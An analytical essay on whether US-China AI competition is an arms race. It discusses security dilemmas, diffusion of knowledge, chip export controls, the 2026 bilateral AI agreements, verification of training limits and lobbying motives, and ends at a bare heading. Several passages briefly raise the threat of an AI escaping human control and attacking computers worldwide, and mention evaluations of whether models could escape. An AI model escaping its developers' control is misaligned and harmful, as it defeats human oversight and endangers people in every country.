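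State-backed pursuit of superintelligence is the hardest case. American officials say they are racing. The White House's AI Action Plan describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and cites the expected economic and military benefits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (both quoted by Arbel and Tokson). The Department of Energy has called AI "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

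These statements are good evidence for Gray's condition that the parties see themselves as adversaries. Hegseth's remark is also evidence that at least one government will accept less safety for more speed. But officials have political reasons to talk about races, and their statements are weak evidence of whether China has the same goal. The money for the most advanced American models also comes mainly from private investors, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a government programme to build one decisive weapon before Germany did. If governments started a similar programme for superintelligence, it would pass the military test, but a rush to build a single invention would look less like the repeated build-ups that Huntington described.

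| Test | Military AI | Commercial frontier models | State-backed superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Yes | Mostly rival companies | Yes, if both governments want it |
| Military purpose | Yes | Not the main purpose, but some models can be used for attack | In part, according to US officials |
| Each side reacts to the other | Probably, alongside other causes | Yes | US officials say so |
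| Abnormal growth | Not in total military budgets; unclear for AI alone | Yes, in private investment | Unclear, since the money is mostly private |

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks that military competition in AI is better described as a security dilemma. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. A family can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbors. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The British correctly saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to Germany.

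This kind of fear can also distort planning. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that favoured building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a similar gap, because it assumes the rival will deploy AGI.

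According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart is very difficult with AI that can hack, because a model that finds flaws for a company to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software, a foreign government could not tell from the model itself whether anyone would use it to attack.

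The dilemma also depends on how much a state would suffer if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that could survive this can wait and see. Jervis's example is the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, but supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". People who disagree about racing for superintelligence often also disagree about whether a country that falls behind can recover.

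### No finish line, and knowledge that spreads

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, argue that it usually can recover. They object to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and AI development doesn't. The AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but the space race had a clear goal, which was to land on the Moon. They argue that one side could win permanently in AI only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission.

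This is a fair criticism of politicians who promise victory, but it doesn't show that "arms race" is the wrong term. Mahnken and colleagues point out that arms races have never had clear finish lines. Britain and Germany, for example, could always have built another battleship.

Arbel and Tokson's second argument is more important. They argue that AI knowledge spreads so quickly that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also copy a model by training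 another on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

Some knowledge spreads much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. AI needs those chips, so a country could learn a new training method quickly and still lack the hardware to use it fully.

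A four-month lead could also matter a lot if AI starts to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, because returns in technology usually diminish and hardware and electricity would limit progress. Amodei and METR have since reported faster progress, which Amodei attributes mainly to AI helping to build its successors. This is some evidence against Arbel and Tokson's view. A short lead still might not become permanent, since rivals can use AI to speed up their research too, but it is now riskier to assume that followers will always catch up in a few months.

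If knowledge does keep spreading quickly, companies and states gain less from being first and have less to fear from falling behind, so they have less reason to race. Leaks would then have some of the effect of open publication in Gan's model, where nobody can get ahead. But a careful leader also couldn't build a big lead and use the extra time to work on safety.

### Invention or adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people are focusing on the wrong contest. In an interview for South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he describes a "diffusion marathon" in which countries build AI into their economies over decades. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. Ding draws on earlier industrial revolutions, explaining in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain got ahead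 less because of its famous cotton mills than because machinery slowly spread through the whole economy.

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, tried to measure the difference in testimony to the US Senate. He sorted the indicators in an international index of innovation into those that measure invention and those that measure diffusion, then averaged each country's world rankings:

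| | Average rank for invention | Average rank for diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

On this measure, China was almost level with the United States in inventing technology but well behind in spreading it. These figures are from 2020 and cover science and technology in general, but more recent data show that AI use is also less widespread in China. In November 2025, 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese people used AI, according to a Microsoft estimate in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. China still had about 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger.

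If the aim is economic growth, Ding's argument is strong and removes much of the reason to rush. A country gains little by having a new model three months early if its businesses need ten years to learn how to use it. But he told the Senate that his testimony was less relevant to military power, where being first with an invention may matter more. His historical cases also involve machines that people had to learn to use. An AI that could do most intellectual work might need much less help to spread, and hacking tools need hardly any. Ding also wrote in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind, not months, but that judgement was out of date within two years, when R1 appeared.

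### When the winner may be the AI

Katja Grace's objection would apply even if AI passed all four tests. In a classic arms race, as she described it in Time, two sides that want to win a war both buy more weapons. Neither gains an advantage and both waste a lot of money, but either would lose if it stopped alone, so each is better off racing. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". A country that hurries could lose control of what it builds, and then hurrying would be a mistake even from a selfish point of view.

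Whether racing is a mistake depends on several factors that the arms race comparison leaves out. Grace lists how much safety a slower pace would add, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much danger each extra racer brings, and how others would respond. The games in "When is racing the rational choice?" show how much these factors can change the answer.

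Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race to build AI even when racing isn't in their interest. This answers the common objection that developers are obviously racing, and say so themselves. Grace compares the situation to a group of champions playing chess very seriously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, and any of them who want a prize are using the wrong strategy.

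The difference matters because people use the race to justify their decisions. Some say that winning is so important that they must go fast even if that greatly harms others. Some also give up on persuading rivals to slow down, because they assume the rivals have too much to gain from speed. Even if others are going fast, both arguments hold only if the incentives reward racing.

Grace therefore suggests a different analogy, in which several cities are hauling huge wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether a given horse contains treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are bringing in horses is not a good reason for a city to want the biggest one.

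Huntington defines an arms race by what rivals do, while Grace defines it by whether they benefit from doing it. AI development could therefore be an arms race in Huntington's sense and a mistake for everyone in it, like the ill-judged build-ups Glaser warns about. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* applies Glaser's idea to new technologies and notes that fears about a rival's capabilities have often turned out to be exaggerated.

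The Trojan horse comparison makes staying out of the race look safer than it might be. Soldiers hidden in one city's horse mainly endanger that city, but an AI that escaped control in one country could attack computers everywhere, including in countries that had held back. This weakens the case for holding back when others don't, but not Grace's main point that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

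### Other names for the contest

Each name for the competition predicts something different, and each leaves something out:

| Description | What it predicts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Rivals match each other's military build-ups until a war, an agreement or exhaustion | Civilian uses, private companies, and AI that escapes its owner's control |
| Security dilemma | States that only want to be safe still alarm each other, and do so less if they can show that their systems are defensive | The profit motive, and states that really do want to dominate |
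| Patent race | Companies spend heavily to be first, hurry most when the contest is close, and may give up if they fall far behind | Harm to people outside the race |
| Contest with shared danger | Everyone goes faster than they would choose together, and would accept a limit that bound all of them | Disagreement about how large the danger is |
| Adoption contest | Advantage builds up over decades and depends on skills and institutions more than on the newest model | Sudden military advantages and catastrophic accidents |
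| Trojan horse race | Rivals hurry to get something that may defeat its owner | The danger from a rival's AI to those who hold back |

Frontier companies' behaviour in 2026 fits two of these descriptions best. The leaders of three rival companies quickly endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Companies that share a danger have reason to welcome a common limit on their speed, while companies in an ordinary patent race would not. But none of the companies slowed down on its own by more than a few weeks at a time, as one would expect if each also wanted to be first. Gan's model combines a prize for speed with a shared danger, and it produces a race without weapons or hostile states.

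## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

Two countries can compete hard over AI without having the same goal. Americans who oppose a slowdown usually point to China. They assume that it wants AGI or superintelligence, as the leading American companies do, and that it would carry on if those companies stopped. If China is instead trying to put ordinary AI into its factories, the United States could slow down frontier development at much less risk than it fears.

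To show that the United States and China are racing to AGI, we would need evidence that both have adopted that goal, have committed money and computing power to it, and change their plans in response to each other. There is plenty of evidence that they respond to each other, but it is much less clear whether they share a goal.

### What the American government wants

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Its recommendations include faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI in government and industry, support for open models and exports of American AI to allies. The prize it describes isn't AGI, and a country could do all of this without building anything smarter than people.

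In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The goal therefore has supporters in Washington, but the recommendation isn't government policy. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of the American work to build AGI, and the government encourages them and mostly leaves them alone.

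In September 2026, President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown from the heads of several AI companies by saying that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*. He added that "whoever wins AI, wins", but didn't say what winning would consist of.

The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so an official who talks about American leadership in super intelligence may just mean chatbots and drones. The phrase is not evidence that the government has a programme to build what researchers call superintelligence.

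### Two readings of China

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, its cabinet, set out in August 2025. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These are targets for use, and neither requires AGI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

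Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that people who say America must beat China to AGI or superintelligence have offered little evidence that China is in that race. He accepts that the two countries compete over AI, but objects to the more specific claim that the Chinese state is rushing towards a technology that would let the winner dominate. Ding's idea that the contest is over adoption supports this view.

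William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, by contrast, see adoption as one of China's routes to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues, describes prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI, and government support for other approaches, including brain-inspired AI. Their study *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes a plan to use AI throughout a large city, where it can learn from real surroundings. If they are right, a target for the use of AI agents doesn't show that China has no interest in AGI.

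China's official wording is ambiguous too. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover the language models that already existed.

Chinese companies are much more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he described it as a step towards superintelligence. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, recently said that AI capable of improving itself will require international cooperation. He evidently expects such AI to matter to Chinese companies too.

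Some leading companies in both countries want AGI, while both governments' main plans emphasise economic strength and widespread use of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is persuasive about the Chinese state as of early 2025 but weaker as a prediction. The Chinese government has more control over its companies than the American government has over its own, so it could quickly adopt the companies' goal if it came to believe AGI was close.

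### Giving models away

China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the adoption reading better. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that over the previous year Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of such models, and American developers for just under 16%. A government that thought it was months away from a decisive strategic advantage would probably not let its companies publish their best work where American rivals could study it.

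But publishing is also a sensible tactic for a company that is behind, because it attracts users who wouldn't pay for a second-best product. If that is the main reason they publish, Chinese companies should become more secretive as they catch up. There is some sign of this, since Thorbecke notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. It may have done so for profit or for safety, so we can't infer much about the state's intentions from this one case. We would learn more if the government began concentrating scarce chips in one or two laboratories and stopped them from publishing.

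### Chips and countermoves

The clearest evidence that each country responds to the other comes from trade in computer chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The following month the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It has revised the rules several times since.

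China has retaliated by restricting minerals that American industry needs. On 2 December 2024 the US tightened its controls on chip exports, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. In autumn 2025 the US extended its export blacklist to affiliates of the Chinese companies already on it, and China announced broad export controls on rare earths.

The two sides then agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to effectively eliminate those controls and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In return, the US delayed the affiliates rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business's *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

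These moves and countermoves show that the two countries are competing over the supplies that AI depends on. They would look much the same whether China wanted chips for AGI or for factory robots, so they are weak evidence of its goal.

Computing power might be better evidence, because training the most advanced models takes so much of it. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the US had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners may conceal theirs. Spending is also lopsided. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on data centres and other investments in 2025 alone.

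The export controls exist to keep China's computing power down, and Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The fivefold gap therefore doesn't show that China is less interested.

Chinese companies' chip orders are more revealing. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry instead, and was probably many years behind.

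If that is right, China is giving up speed now for independence later, which would be an odd choice if it believed the race would be over in two years. But there are other explanations. Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success, and Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had moved to restrict these rentals a few days before he spoke, which suggests that American officials thought they were significant.

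### How far behind is China?

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking.

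Neither figure exactly measures the gap between the two countries, because both leave out models that companies keep to themselves. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, while Alibaba's closed model could narrow the gap. Moonshot also reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke, so a low hacking score may reflect caution as well as lack of skill. China seems to be between three and seven months behind, with a real possibility that the gap is larger.

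That range matters because the size of a lead limits how many safety precautions the leader can take and still stay ahead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week training delay, it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead but about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months.

This arithmetic assumes that China would continue at full speed. If part of its progress comes from learning from American models, a pause in America would slow China too. Suppose that a share d of Chinese progress depends on American advances and stops when they stop. A pause of t months then shrinks the lead by only

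(1 − d)t months.

If d is one half, China gains a month and a half from a three-month American pause. Nobody knows the value of d, and Chinese companies could keep learning for a while from models already on sale. But d surely isn't zero, given how quickly methods have spread from American companies to Chinese ones. People who say that China gains a month from every month of American delay are assuming that d is zero.

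A narrow lead makes it harder for the United States to slow down alone, but it probably makes it easier for both countries to slow down together. If China were two years behind, a freeze would keep it behind, and it would have good reason to refuse. When the two countries are nearly level, they give up similar things by stopping.

Researchers disagree about how much a country could lose by falling behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If so, even a large lead wouldn't let one side safely invade the other. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that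 a government may still attack first if it wrongly believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments agreed

The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They announced more details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two commitments in very similar words.

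The accounts differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows that a point one side describes as settled may not appear in the other's version.

People have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. That system would presumably cover an AI that broke into foreign computers, but it might not cover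 one that escaped and was caught before it did any damage, which is the kind of warning another developer could learn most from.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, soon wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". Stan notes that the US had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. So American officials were willing to talk to China about accidents but opposed the kind of international body that might enforce a joint slowdown.

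By 11 November, Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik International's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation.

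The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of "major" actions and operations. The difference matters because a drone choosing its own target might break the broader rule without being a major operation. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention military AI or joint guardrails. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

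| Subject | Where it is recorded | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments' written lists, September | What each side will disclose |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written lists, September | What counts as an incident |
| Military crisis communication | Chinese written list, September | The text, which the armed forces had yet to agree |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, November | What they are |
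| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and how to check |
| AI under human control | Chinese written account of Xi's remarks, November | What either country would have to do |

In November 2024, the Biden administration stated in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but it is a weaker commitment because it is a spoken summary by one side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts still considered the September steps useful because working groups could stop disputes from escalating. That is a reasonable hope, but none of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI.

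### China and the calls for a slowdown

China first responded officially to the American calls for pacing in September, when its foreign ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Many Americans would take this as proof that China will never slow down.

But the ministry had a particular reason to object. Amodei's September essay also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and his plan left coordination with authoritarian governments until last. A Chinese official could easily read this as a plan to keep China behind. Later that month, China called its new dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China rejected the American account of the problem but was still willing to discuss safety.

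Nobody with the authority to do so had offered China a mutual slowdown. The proposals came from companies, and Trump had rejected slowing down on the grounds that China would catch up. We therefore don't know how China would respond to a real offer. The foreign ministry's remarks are weak evidence, because governments often denounce a rival's proposal in public before negotiating over it.

China's domestic policies suggest that its officials take some of the same dangers seriously. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Companies have also begun to do more about safety. An analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found safety reports for only 3.6% of them, according to Thorbecke. Since then, Tencent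 has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek has hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

The published tests make it harder to argue that Chinese developers ignore safety altogether. They aren't evidence that China would accept a limit on speed, because publishing tests doesn't slow a company down much. Thorbecke adds that the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten its control, which is a plausible self-interested motive for safety.

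### Could either side check?

If the two countries are in a stag hunt, each would slow down only if it were fairly sure that the other had too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same data centre can serve both customers and an army. To tell civilian from military use, inspectors would need to look so closely that they might learn the other country's military and commercial secrets.

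The best hope is to check the hardware. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so satellites can find many of the buildings where one could take place. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out what happens inside them. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, and the owner would have to show how each recorded model was trained. The inspectors could confirm this by repeating small parts of the training.

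Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If a share f of a country's chips hold traces of a forbidden run, the probability that a check of n chips finds at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 95%. But the calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about. China could use smuggled or domestically made chips, and America could have secret military data centres.

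Export controls make monitoring harder in the long run because they encourage China to build its own chips, which American officials can't count at the factory or equip with monitoring features. The AI Action Plan suggests using location checks on American chips to detect smuggling, but in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. China is unlikely to trust a device that the United States installs alone to enforce its export controls, so the two countries would probably have to design the monitoring together.

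The current gap also determines how quickly each side would need to detect cheating. Suppose both agree to halve their speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. It would gain half a month on America every month, so a three-month American lead would last six months, and a lead of six and a half months would last thirteen. That would give America some time to notice. China would have no such margin, because it is already behind and any American cheating would immediately widen the gap. Reliable verification may therefore matter even more to China than to America, although Americans raise the problem more often.

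Some promises are much easier to check than others:

| Promise | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Not to release a model's weights | Yes, because a release is public |
| Not to train above a certain size | Partly, with satellites, chip records and inspections |
| To report AI incidents | Only those that affect others or leak |
| Not to use AI to speed up AI research | Hardly, without access inside companies |
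| To keep humans in military decisions | Hardly, because a software change could remove them |

A limit on the size of training runs could also miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning, the same weakness Kaplan saw in a limit on loss. Companies can spread some reinforcement learning over smaller data centres.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest a more modest approach, in which leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military systems to look different from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The cartel could help reassure each side about the other's weapons, but it wouldn't help if the main danger is a civilian model that escapes control.

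Openness also has drawbacks. According to Chow, former American officials support the AI talks partly because the talks could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can read such arguments too, and they give it a reason to say as little as possible. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is uncertainty about a rival's progress, so a faster but more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes people cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being transparent while they race, and neither government has yet agreed even to say what counts as an incident.

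## Does race talk serve its users, and does it help cause a race?

Critics say that people who talk about an AI race do so for their own benefit, for example to avoid regulation, and that such talk helps cause the race. Either claim could be true without the other, since a lobbyist can exploit a race that already exists and a sincere warning can start one.

### China as an argument against regulation

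In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson collected examples of supporters citing competition with China to defend this moratorium. The leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Vice President Vance used the same argument against pausing for safety, saying Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

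The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Competition with China was a poor argument for much of what the moratorium would have done. Many state laws dealt with cloned voices, faked election videos or software that screens job applicants, and blocking those laws would have done little to help America build better frontier models. Supporters had a better argument about the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, but that cost would exist even without a race.

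The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had for years combined opposition to regulation with appeals to national competition. In 2023 its co-founder Marc Andreessen proposed that companies build AI aggressively and without government interference, partly to counter Chinese dominance, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called start-ups critical to "American technology supremacy" and bad government policies the greatest threat to them. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to test them and reduce the risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed the bill, and Fortune (2024) called the campaign a "winning crusade".

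After the Senate vote, the campaign moved to elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

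Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost.

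The money achieved less in the general election. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Candidates lose for many reasons, so this doesn't show that voters rejected the argument about China. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want stricter rules, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

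### The charge against those who want to slow down

Andreessen had also made the opposite accusation in 2023, that big AI companies wanted strict rules in order to "make sure that there’s no sort of competition" from start-ups and open-source developers (Fortune, 2023). He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it. In July 2026 his partner Ben Horowitz defended open models against a growing push to restrict them, and discussed what might happen if a few frontier companies came to dominate AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *The Fight Over Open Source AI*).

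The accusation became much more common in September 2026, when Amodei called for pacing. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied within hours that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture.

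Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) quotes Sacks with approval. The newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, points out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares, and that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computers over ten years. Both show that Anthropic expected to keep growing, but neither contradicts the essay, because Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

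The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow gives a fuller economic explanation in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026). He starts from the fact that customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company that spends billions on a better model loses its advantage as soon as a rival releases a better one still. All the companies would like to stop this spending, but an agreement not to compete would be illegal, and customers could turn to cheap Chinese models. Doctorow thinks fear of superintelligence solves both problems, because it gives the government a reason to allow the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

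In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow adds that technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly promising not to recruit one another's engineers. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that Amodei wanted an exemption from American antitrust law. But a company that sincerely wanted to coordinate on safety would need the same exemption, so we can't infer the motive from the request. Doctorow's explanation also depends on much of the racing argument being right, because if companies want to stop and can't do so alone, competition is making them go faster than they would choose together.

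Other writers think the companies may be both sincere and self-interested. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, notes that a slower pace would give the leading companies time to deal with problems their fast progress created. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on ever more capable models is the best sales pitch. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that a pause could delay stricter laws, burden smaller competitors with expensive standards, and give companies an excuse if their models stopped improving. The suggestion about an excuse looks weak now, because METR found in November that progress was still very fast.

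Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff do, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if Anthropic's funders pay them as much as the staff, they won't be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

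Karpf's point about pay is good, and it applies even if everyone involved is honest. His broader complaint, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, has been less convincing since November, when Amodei proposed laws requiring testing, audits and speed limits.

The critics and the people who want to go faster have interests too. At a San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, Nvidia's chief executive advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

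| Who | What they want | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Few rules, and freedom for open models | Lower costs for the start-ups it invests in |
| Nvidia | Faster development | More sales of chips to everyone in the race |
| Anthropic | A common slowdown, with chip controls on China | A protected lead over smaller and Chinese rivals |
| Global Times | No slowdown led by American companies | Wider use of Chinese models |

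### What a motive can show

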